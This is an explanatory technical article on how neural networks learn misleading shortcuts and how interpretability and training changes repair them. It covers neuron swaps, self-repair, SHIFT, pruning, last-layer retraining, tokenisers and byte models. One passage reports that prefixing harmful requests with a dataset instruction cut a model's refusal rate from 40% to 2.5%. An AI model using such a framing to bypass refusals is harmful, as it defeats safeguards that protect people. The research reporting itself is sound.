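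In 2024, language models often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Steinhardt's talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, given that year, lists this error among the puzzles studied with Monitor, an interface from the research organisation Transluce that combines attribution with automatic neuron labels. Transluce implicated neurons tied to dates and to Bible verses. The models may have treated the numbers like dates or verses. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model using this shortcut would call 9.11 larger.

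But a neuron that responds to verse numbers might respond to any two numbers with a mark between them, a pattern the model would need to detect to read decimals. As with the "year" neuron, a label based on the texts where a neuron is most active may not describe what the neuron does in a calculation.

Swapping activations between two versions of the question could help to distinguish these possibilities. Writing 9.8 as 9.80 doesn't change its value, but a model that compares the digits after the point as whole numbers should get the answer right, since 80 is more than 11. If copying the suspected neurons' activations from the 9.80 question into the 9.8 question corrects the answer, those neurons carry the error. The investigator should also check that copying the activations of an equal number of randomly chosen active neurons doesn't correct the answer, and that the suspected neurons still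 affect answers about the order of verses, as they should.

### When other parts of the model compensate

Ablating a neuron can have little effect even when the neuron matters, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one attention layer, another had a larger effect. The more important components were also more likely to be robust to ablation, so ranking components by the effect of removing them can give the wrong order.

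Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

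Some of the compensation came from neurons that normally offset part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In a smaller model, the neurons that compensated most differed between prompts, and no neuron was among the top ten in more than 16% of cases.

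Another part of the compensation was a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component tends to shorten the stream, so normalisation scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shortened the residual stream on all the tokens examined, while replacing the head's activation with one from unrelated text did so on 91%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been contributing to that score. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

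Earlier researchers doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does, at least in the task they studied, and that nothing new switches on after an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps between their values on the true and the false statement, and measured how much later units contributed to the correct verdict.

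They describe each step by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 at the neuron's normal activation, 0 halfway to its value on the partner statement, and −1 at the partner's value. Within this range, a later unit's contribution was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If a unit has $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, it contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 at the halfway point and 3 after a full swap. The slope is the same throughout, although the unit can look as if it starts compensating only once the swap begins. Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. The fitted lines also predicted results at intermediate doses that the researchers had not used to fit them.

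The dose scale also shows how extreme zero ablation can be. The reference-number neuron has an activation of 4.5 in the letter with the number and 3.5 in the letter without it. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of −8 in the first letter, far beyond the range in which the straight line holds. In the second letter, it is a dose of +8, which is like exaggerating the absence of the number eightfold.

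Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose later units whose output vectors strongly affected words such as "true" and "false", so the high share with negative slopes may not hold for other units. If they are right, compensation is less of a problem for finding shortcuts than for ranking individual neurons or predicting the effect of removing one permanently. An investigator looking for shortcuts wants to know how much a cue moves the final answer, and any opposition that was already present should count towards that total. To reduce errors from compensation, an investigator can keep activations within the range between paired inputs, swap groups of neurons as well as single ones, and compare the total effect with what the neuron adds directly.

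### Neurons or SAE features?

An investigator can apply the same interventions to neurons or to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The main argument for testing SAE features is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key barrier to interpreting language models. If the reference-number neuron also responds to Korean text, ablating it affects how the model processes both, and its role in the circuit is hard to describe. An SAE feature that responds only to reference numbers would avoid both problems.

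Arora and colleagues reply that an SAE only approximates the model. Using neurons involves no such approximation. In their comparison, the SAE's reconstruction error could be included in the circuit if its attribution was high enough, so some of an SAE circuit's faithfulness may come from the error. The problem can be larger with cross-layer transcoders, which the Anthropic researchers used for the Dallas question. These learn features that replace the MLPs' computation. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that its best cross-layer transcoder reached a token accuracy of only 59%.

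This is a good argument for testing neurons first, but circuits of equal size are not equally easy to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and some of their most informative neurons have labels that don't indicate their role. When a group of neurons clearly carries a cue but no sensible label fits them, SAE features may help describe what the group represents. The investigator can then check that description on the neurons, since a swap there acts on the model itself.

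## Removing or overriding the neurons behind a shortcut

Once swaps have shown that certain neurons carry a misleading cue to the answer, an investigator can try to break the shortcut without training the model again from the start. The repair has four steps:

1. Choose the neurons, or SAE features, that respond to something irrelevant to the task.
2. Hold their activations at a constant value, such as zero, on every input.
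3. If necessary, retrain a small part of the model, such as its last layer.
4. Measure accuracy again on examples where the cue misleads.

Holding the reference-number neuron in the bank example at any constant value stops it from responding differently to letters with and without a number. But zero is far below the neuron's usual activation, so holding it there would also lower the score of "declined" on every letter, and the model would approve more applicants, including those with weak finances. Holding the neuron at its average activation largely avoids this.

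### Letting a person choose what to delete

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier was a single linear layer that took its input from Pythia-70M, whose weights stayed fixed.

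In data like these, gender predicts every label as well as profession does, so the labels cannot determine which cue a classifier should use. But a person who knows the intended task can delete whatever reveals the subject's gender to the classifier.

The method, called SHIFT, does this with SAE features. The researchers used attribution to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. They looked at the general text that most activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. For example, they removed a feature that responded to words about women and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In another version, they also retrained the linear layer on the original, biased data.

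They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from their reported accuracies for profession and for gender (how often the prediction matched the subject's gender).

| Classifier | Accuracy where gender helps | Accuracy where gender misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
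| 55 features deleted | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, last layer retrained | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

Deleting the features reduced the gap between the two kinds of example from about 75 points to 8, and retraining reduced it to 4. Gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so retraining did not penalize the classifier for using it again. Apparently little information about gender remained in a form that a linear layer could easily use. Retraining more of the model might have allowed it to use gender again.

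This experiment used a small model and only two professions, but later work has extended the method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a language model instead of a person to judge features, and reports improvements for both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Results with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the judge's decisions seem to have mattered less than the initial ranking of features. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) select features by sparse linear regression, which needs no backward passes, and report comparable accuracy with much less computation.

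*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from SAEs specialised to the subject area. However, it chose the features by their effect on gender predictions in balanced data, so it loses SHIFT's main advantage of not needing such data.

### Why the same method failed with neurons

Marks and colleagues also tried applying SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly when the sentences contained capital letters or numbers, so they couldn't tell whether it affected gender or profession. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters scored the interpretability of the important neurons for this task at 36 on average, compared with 81.5 for the important SAE features.

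The researchers instead used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons most responsible for gender predictions and fixed their activations at their average values. Accuracy on the worst group rose only to 41.5%, even though this method used labels that SHIFT did not.

The comparison is probably unfair to neurons. Marks and colleagues also counted coordinates of the residual stream and attention output as neurons, although these have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues needed far larger circuits with such coordinates than with MLP neurons. Removing 55 units of each kind also removes unequal shares of the mechanism. On subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, but fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms to account for most of it. Their result is good evidence that a person can't choose units without understanding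 them, but weaker evidence that deleting the right MLP neurons would fail.

### Choosing neurons without reading them

Another approach removes neurons without interpreting them. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, suppose that some of the neurons that most influence a model's confident answers exploit patterns peculiar to one dataset. They take ten examples of a task and use Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the score of the model's preferred token, whether or not that token is correct. They then try removing the most influential 5% to 40% of neurons in a single layer, repeat this for different layers, and keep the layer and percentage that give the highest accuracy. They remove a neuron by setting its gate weights to zero, which makes its activation zero on every input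 because $\phi(0) = 0$.

The table shows test accuracy before and after pruning, in per cent.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| Sentiment, two labels (SST-2) | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
| Sentiment, five labels (SST-5) | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |

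Removing random neurons changed these scores by at most 0.03 points, so the choice of neurons matters. But this doesn't show that the influential neurons carried shortcuts, because the researchers didn't identify any cue or test the model on examples where a cue misleads. If a model answers "yes" too often, for example, the neurons that push it towards "yes" will rank highly, and removing some of them will improve accuracy even if no shortcut was involved.

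The intervention also removes many neurons. For Llama on BoolQ, the best setting pruned 35% of a layer, or about 5,000 neurons. It is not entirely clear how much labelled data the method needs, because Ali and colleagues say in one place that they chose the layer and share using the same ten examples, and in another that they used a held-out validation set. When they picked ten examples that Llama already answered correctly, accuracy on BoolQ rose even further, to 85.3%. Those examples alone could not have shown which layer to prune, because no setting can improve on ten right answers out of ten.

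### Neurons that store the exceptions

A neuron can affect accuracy on misleading examples without encoding the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes what seem to be such neurons in image classifiers. The main test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The exceptions in the training set are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

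The researchers set one to three neurons to zero, choosing those with the largest weights or those whose weights had the largest loss gradients. (In ResNet-50, a "neuron" means a channel, the map of activations produced by one filter.) Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the exceptions but by only about 2 points on the other images. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, it changed by about 10 points for blond men, who are rare in the dataset.

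Removing these neurons generally lowered accuracy on the exceptions, and only on training images. In one case, zeroing three neurons changed training accuracy on waterbirds over land by 10.7 points, or six of the 56 images, while test accuracy on the same group changed by 0.3 points. The neurons had apparently helped the network memorise individual exceptions to the background rule, rather than implementing the rule itself. Memorising those exceptions does not help the network classify a new waterbird on land.

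The researchers repair the network with a form of fine-tuning. At the start of each pass through the data, they make a copy of the network without the top 0.01% of neurons by weight or gradient. They then train the full network to label each image correctly and to represent it the way the copy represents an altered version of it. With the better of the two ways of choosing neurons, worst-group test accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA. For ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, it rose from 52.7% to 76.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 56.7% on CelebA.

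It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from the chosen neurons. Using cross-entropy instead of squared error for the labels cut the first result from 80.9% to 71.3%, and the reported comparisons don't include a copy with random neurons removed. The experiments also didn't involve language models.

### Retraining only the last layer

A simpler alternative to all of these methods requires no knowledge of neurons. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a classifier in the ordinary way, then keep the rest of the network unchanged while replacing its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which every combination of cue and label is equally common. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

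| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence inference) | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | mentions of social groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue is usually right. On CelebA, retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by 41 points, compared with 11 in You and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of network and started from almost the same accuracy. If balanced data exist, it is therefore the obvious method to try first.

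Removing or overriding the neurons behind a shortcut works because a network often learns the right features even when it relies on the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on bird images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

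Retraining the last layer also has an advantage over deleting neurons when the cue can affect the correct answer. In MultiNLI, "never" makes the model too likely to predict that two sentences contradict each other, but the word can also be the reason they do. Deleting every neuron that responds to negation would remove both the shortcut and information the task requires. A retrained last layer can reduce the weight on those neurons without setting it to zero.

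Last-layer retraining fails if the last layer lacks the right features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and that worst-group accuracy improves significantly when the new classifier can use features from every layer. Retraining also requires a small dataset unaffected by spurious features, according to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023).

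Sometimes no such dataset exists. Marks and colleagues give the example of classes that each come from a different source, so that anything peculiar to a source also predicts the class. But someone who knows the cue can often create balanced data by editing it, as with the behavioural test's paired letters, with and without a reference number. Knowledge of neurons or features therefore adds most when nobody knows what the cue is, or when the cue is too entangled with the rest of the text to edit. SHIFT can help in both cases, because the person judges each feature's relevance without needing to know the cue in advance.

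### How a repair can fail

Deleting polysemantic neurons may damage unrelated abilities, which would raise the model's loss on ordinary text or lower its scores on other tasks. SHIFT largely avoids this problem if the edited model serves only one classifier. The problem matters more for a general-purpose model, but Ali and colleagues tested each pruned model only on the task they had pruned it for.

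Damage can extend to very common features. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied pruning that removes individual weights to make a model smaller, not to remove shortcuts. After they removed the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, a new SAE contained close matches for 76% of the rarest fifth of the original features but only 15% of the most common fifth. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on text, rose from 64 to 333. Such pruning is much more drastic than deleting a few neurons, but the result is a reason to check a repaired model on ordinary text as well as specialised tasks. Features that survived had no more effect on the model's output than those that didn't, so an investigator should judge a repair by the model's answers rather than by which features disappeared.

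Deleting too many neurons can also destroy the ability the repair was meant to protect. When You and colleagues used gradients to choose which neurons to delete from the copy, and increased the share deleted from 0.01% to 10%, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 76.6% to 0.04%.

A shortcut may survive in neurons that were not deleted. If several neurons detect the same cue, like the redundant groups Shilov and colleagues found, deleting some of them will hardly change the performance gap between examples where the cue helps and examples where it misleads. The gap may also shrink at first and widen again with further training, because any remaining neuron that detects the cue can still reduce the loss. The gender shortcut that SHIFT removed did not return, but that test retrained only one linear layer. It is worth measuring the gap again after fine-tuning the whole model on data that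 contains the cue.

Finally, the improvement may disappear on a new dataset. If an investigator used one dataset to choose the neurons, the layer and the share to remove, those choices may have adapted the model to that dataset's wording or mix of answers. A repair can also reduce a model's reliance on one cue but have little effect on others. Kirichenko and colleagues made an image classifier less dependent on backgrounds, but its accuracy improved only slightly on ImageNet-R, a set of images that differ from ordinary photographs mainly in ways other than background.

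### What to measure before and after

These measurements, taken before the repair and again afterwards, would reveal most such failures:

- **The cue's effect:** accuracy where the cue helps, where it misleads, and on the worst group, using examples that played no part in choosing the neurons.
- **Ordinary performance:** average accuracy on the task and the balance of answers, such as how often the model says "declined".
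- **Legitimate uses of the cue:** for the bank's letters, whether the model can still answer "What is my reference number?"
- **Side effects:** loss on ordinary text and accuracy on unrelated tasks.
- **Transfer:** the cue's effect in a second dataset for the same task.
- **Controls:** the same results after removing an equal number of random active neurons and, if balanced data exist, after retraining only the last layer.
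- **Recovery:** the cue's effect after any further training.

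## Changing the training data, the tokeniser and the architecture

Removing neurons from a trained model leaves the training data unchanged, so the shortcut can return if training continues. A developer can instead change the data, the tokeniser that splits text into tokens, or the design of the model's layers. Research on neurons guided only the changes to the layers. Behavioural tests and measurements of loss led to the changes to data and tokenisers, and any evidence from inside the models came afterwards.

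### Sharing sentence patterns between subjects

Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject area, because the models they fine-tuned came to depend on familiar ones. They define a pattern as spuriously predictive of a subject when it is much more common in that subject than in the whole dataset. Developers can check for such patterns before training.

Suppose half of the questions in a training set are about geography and half are about cookery. If 90% of the geography questions use pattern A and 90% of the cookery questions use pattern B, knowing a question's pattern reduces the uncertainty about its subject from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If both subjects use the two patterns equally often, knowing the pattern doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

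Adding patterns is not enough if the subjects don't share them. With ten patterns for geography and ten different ones for cookery, the pattern would still identify the subject every time, and the model would have twenty associations to learn instead of two. This might delay the model in learning the shortcut, as extra watermark patterns did in Marty and colleagues' experiment, but the shortcut would still be useful. Some patterns should stay unevenly distributed across subjects, because a question that starts with "Where" usually asks about a place.

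Shaib and colleagues did not examine any neurons or train a model on more varied data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They do give another reason to try more varied data, which is that the form of a request may affect whether a model refuses it. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. The researchers then began each request with an instruction to come up with a question to which the following text was the answer, and the refusal rate fell to 2.5%. The instruction came from a reasoning dataset that contains no refusals.

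The sentence pattern can't explain most of this drop. A version of the instruction reworded with synonyms kept the same pattern, but the model still refused 35.7% of the requests. The original instruction also changes the task, since inventing a question is different from carrying out the request. Instructions from a mathematics dataset often had the opposite effect, and one raised the refusal rate to 65% when it came after the request.

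The same approach should work for layout. A developer could use the grammar that Sclar and colleagues wrote for testing prompt formats to give each training prompt a random format, so that the format is unrelated to the task or the answer. The developer should keep some formats out of training to test whether the model handles new ones. The model should still follow explicit instructions about the format of its reply, such as a request for JSON.

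### Repeating the hard examples

Diversifying the data only works if developers already suspect a particular cue. Another method looks for examples on which the loss stays high, and doesn't require knowing why. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) address simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. They argue that an example's loss can fall as soon as a model picks up a familiar phrase or sentence pattern, even if it hasn't learned the reasoning. Examples that stay difficult probably lack such a cue.

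In a simplified attention model, the time needed to learn a feature is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the feature's strength in the data. A feature half as strong therefore takes about four times as long to learn. Repeating the examples that contain only weak features makes those features stronger, so the model learns them sooner.

For language models, the method has three steps:

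1. Train a small model on the data for a third of a pass, and record its loss on every example at five points.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to how their losses changed.
3. Add copies of the examples in the cluster with the higher average loss, and train the larger model on the result.

The small model was Pythia-70M, and the data was MathInstruct, a collection of about 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. About 38% of the examples counted as hard. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

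| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Hard examples repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.5 | 58.0 |

The paper's "up to 18%" gain is Gemma's 3.2-point rise expressed relative to its low starting accuracy. The extra training steps don't explain the gains, because repeating the same number of random examples made almost no difference to the average for Qwen or Llama, and repeating easy ones lowered it by about 1.5 points.

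Rephrasing the hard problems worked less well than copying them. The researchers had a language model write new problems with the same solutions, but only about half of these were hard. Using them instead of copies raised Llama's average to 29.1% and lowered Qwen's to 53.8%. Combining copies and new problems worked best for Llama, at 31.9%, but slightly worse than copies alone for Qwen.

These experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, not reliance on a surface cue. The bank's letters illustrate how the method might weaken a shortcut. A model that relies on the reference number has a loss of 0.07 bits on a letter where the number helps and 4.3 bits on one where it misleads, so the hard cluster should contain most of these exceptions. If every exception appeared twice, the number would mislead in 9.5% of letters instead of 5%. Under the compression account, the finances rule would then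 win after about 22,000 letters instead of 35,000.

But a letter with a clerical error also has a high loss, and repeating that letter in training teaches the model the error. A model can also memorise repeated exceptions without learning a better rule, as You and colleagues' image classifiers apparently did. Examining the neurons that respond to the hard examples might help distinguish these cases, but Gangavarapu and colleagues selected examples by loss alone.

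### When a strong shortcut helps

Repeating the exceptions makes a cue less reliable in training, which is also the aim of balancing a dataset. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report a case where a more reliable cue led models to learn better rules. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers, each from 0 to 19, was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on 2,048 examples where it was always wrong.

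Each figure below is the percentage of 30 training runs, with different random starting weights, that got every test example right at some point.

| How often the shortcut is right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute this to the shortcut becoming saturated. Once a network relies on the shortcut, the examples that fit it have a loss close to zero and little further influence on the weights. The exceptions still have a large loss, and a network with enough capacity can use the remaining gradient to learn the real rule, while the smaller network keeps using the shortcut.

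The bank example has the same imbalance. The push is 0.95 on letters where the number is misleading and 0.05 on the rest, a ratio of 19. For a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the same reasoning gives a ratio of 9. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks, which kept using the shortcut, and 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head networks.

This is consistent with gradient starvation, because the ratio compares individual examples. The exceptions provide less total training signal than they would if the network had not learned the shortcut. Once the shortcut saturates, the overall signal is weaker, but a larger share of it comes from examples that only the better rule gets right.

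Another possible reason for the failures at 50% is that partly solving the task doesn't improve a network's predictions. If the numbers are independent, knowing four of them doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the other four numbers have an even sum in 90% of examples, which may give the network a pattern to learn first. This would also explain why a shortcut that was right less often than chance helped in a version with three possible answers. In that version, 93% of the larger networks succeeded when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, and none did when it was right 33% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

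Many language tasks are easier to learn from balanced data because a single feature partly predicts the answer. For example, an applicant's income alone helps predict whether a bank should lend, so a model can improve gradually. Chou and Hoang's result is therefore a weak reason to leave a language dataset unbalanced, especially since Kirichenko and colleagues greatly improved worst-group accuracy by retraining the last layer on balanced data.

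The networks trained for 15,000 passes over 16,384 examples, whereas language models see most of their training text only a few times. A second layer gave no advantage on one of the four main tasks, where the best one-layer networks succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer networks in 27%. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached a perfect score at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the score that the shortcut alone gives.

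Evidence from the networks' attention heads is consistent with the account, though the account was not derived from it and the researchers describe the evidence as correlational. At the 90% setting, one-layer, one-head networks ended up giving almost all of their attention to the largest number. Two-layer, two-head networks that learned the real rule gave it 22% of their attention on average, compared with 62% for those that didn't.

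### When the cue is always right

Neither hard examples nor saturation can help if the training data contain no exceptions. By the compression account, a surface rule that is never wrong needs no extra bits, so adding more letters of the same kind can't favour the finances rule. Chou and Hoang did not train on data where the shortcut was always right, but their mechanism depends on exceptions, so it should also fail without them.

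Changing a small part of the training data can remove a surface rule's advantage even when adding more of the same data would not. Suppose the bank has 100,000 letters in which the number is never wrong, and the finances rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the surface rule. Adding another 100,000 such letters would not change that difference. But if someone edited about 1,300 of the original letters so that the number pointed the wrong way, the surface rule would need about 10,000 extra bits in total, which would bring the two rules level. The investigator could use the paired letters from the behavioural test for this, as long as some were kept for testing.

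### How a small edit changes the tokens

Some sensitivity to form arises before the model does any computation, when the tokeniser splits the text. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Suppose a toy tokeniser has learned to merge "l" with "o", then "lo" with "a", and then "loa" with "n". It would split four versions of the same word as follows:

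| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| loan | loan | 1 |
| Loan | L, o, a, n | 4 |
| LOAN | L, O, A, N | 4 |
| lo an | lo, space, a, n | 4 |

None of the merges applies to "Loan", because the tokeniser treats "L" and "l" as unrelated characters. Real tokenisers have far larger vocabularies, in which "Loan", "loan" and "loan" with a space before it are often each a single token. But each token has its own vector, so the model has to learn from the training text that they mean nearly the same thing. The "weather" neuron in OPT responds to four spellings, which suggests that models learn this for common words, but they have much less opportunity to learn it for unusual spellings such as "lOaN".

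One remedy is subword regularisation, which varies the tokenisation during training. For example, the tokeniser might skip each merge with a probability of 10%. The word "loan" needs three merges, so it would stay whole about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$) and otherwise reach the model in pieces. This trains the model to recognise words from different pieces, so it should matter less where the tokeniser splits them. However, the text takes up more tokens, and no choice of merges turns "LOAN" into "loan", so capitals need separate treatment.

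Neuron-level findings are consistent with using varied tokenisation as a remedy, though the remedy was not based on them. Building on Busigin and Pinter's work on how early layers reassemble words, investigators can test whether varied tokenisation has helped by comparing the model's vectors for whole and split words before and after training.

### Models that read bytes

A more radical option is to drop the tokeniser and have the model read bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each unaccented English letter is one byte, so "loan" and "Loan" differ in one of their four bytes. But English text has four or five times as many bytes as tokens, so running a full-sized transformer on every byte takes a lot of computation.

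*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes BLT, a model that avoids most of this extra computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small byte-level language model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and BLT starts a new patch where the uncertainty is high. A light encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes the vectors, and a light decoder converts the results back into bytes. Predictable stretches of text form long patches, so the large transformer runs less often.

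H-Net, the model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide text as part of its ordinary training. Its two-stage version groups bytes into short segments, then groups those into longer ones. The first stage mostly starts segments at spaces and the first letters of words. The second often keeps phrases like "such as" together.

Both projects tested robustness on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible of four endings for a passage. They damaged the text in five ways: dropping letters, repeating letters, randomising capitals, putting everything in capitals, and putting everything in capitals with spaces between them. The last column below shows how much of each model's accuracy above chance (25%) remained.

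| Model | Clean text | Damaged text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, 8B, tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% | 59% |
| BLT, 8B, same data | 80.6% | 64.3% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, tokens, 16 times the data | 80.7% | 64.3% | 71% |
| Standard transformer, 1.3B, tokens | 58.0% | 32.3% | 22% |
| H-Net, two stages, 1.6B, same data | 62.2% | 40.9% | 43% |

Reading bytes clearly helped, even though neither BLT nor H-Net trained on deliberately damaged text. A token model trained on 16 times as much data matched BLT's average score, so a developer with enough text can apparently get similar robustness to such noise while still using tokens. Spelling is harder to learn from extra data. BLT scored 99.9% on a spelling test, while a token model trained on the same data as BLT scored 1.1%.

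Learning where to divide the text mattered less than reading bytes. A version of H-Net that divided the text at spaces averaged 39.8% on damaged text, close to the two-stage version's 40.9% and slightly above the one-stage version's 38.6%. Neither kind of division helped with spaced-out capitals, on which the H-Net models and the token model all scored about 31%.

These comparisons gave the byte models and their token-based counterparts the same training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The byte models may still be slower in practice, because existing software is optimised for token models, and BLT's developers say that their implementation may not yet run as fast. A successor, *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026), addresses this problem. Byte models also need enough training data to overtake token models. The two-stage H-Net started out worse than the 1.3B token model and overtook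 it after 30 billion bytes, while the one-stage version needed 100 billion.

Converting an existing model to read bytes takes less computation than training a new one, but loses some ability. One version of BLT, a byte model, was built around Llama 3.1's weights and trained on a further 220 billion tokens' worth of text. It scored 63.7% on the MMLU exam, compared with 66.3% for the original Llama model. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the score fell from 83.4% to 66.6%.

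These tests damaged only characters. A byte model can still rely on a word, a sentence pattern or a reference number, and nothing in its design makes it less likely to. BLT even makes short character sequences easier to use, because it looks up a learned vector for each run of three to eight bytes. Its developers consider these vectors vital for matching the performance of token models. In a test with a 1B model, adding the vectors lowered the loss from 0.850 to as little as 0.826 bits per byte.

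### Making neurons easier to read

Changes to a model's architecture have a more direct connection with neuron-level research. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, to make MLP neurons less polysemantic. It replaces the usual nonlinearity with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_j = x_j\,\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}},$$

where $x_j$ is the input to neuron $j$ and the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ give the first neuron an activation of 2.6, close to its input. The inputs $(3, 3, 3, 3)$ give each neuron only 0.75. A feature that has a neuron to itself therefore gets through almost unchanged, while one spread over several neurons is weakened, so training has a reason to give features their own neurons.

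SoLU does not rule out superposition, because the normalisation step after the nonlinearity can scale weak activations back up. A feature spread thinly over many neurons may therefore still reach later layers.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further by limiting the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These models learn to work with few connections from the start, whereas pruning removes connections that a finished model has learned to use.

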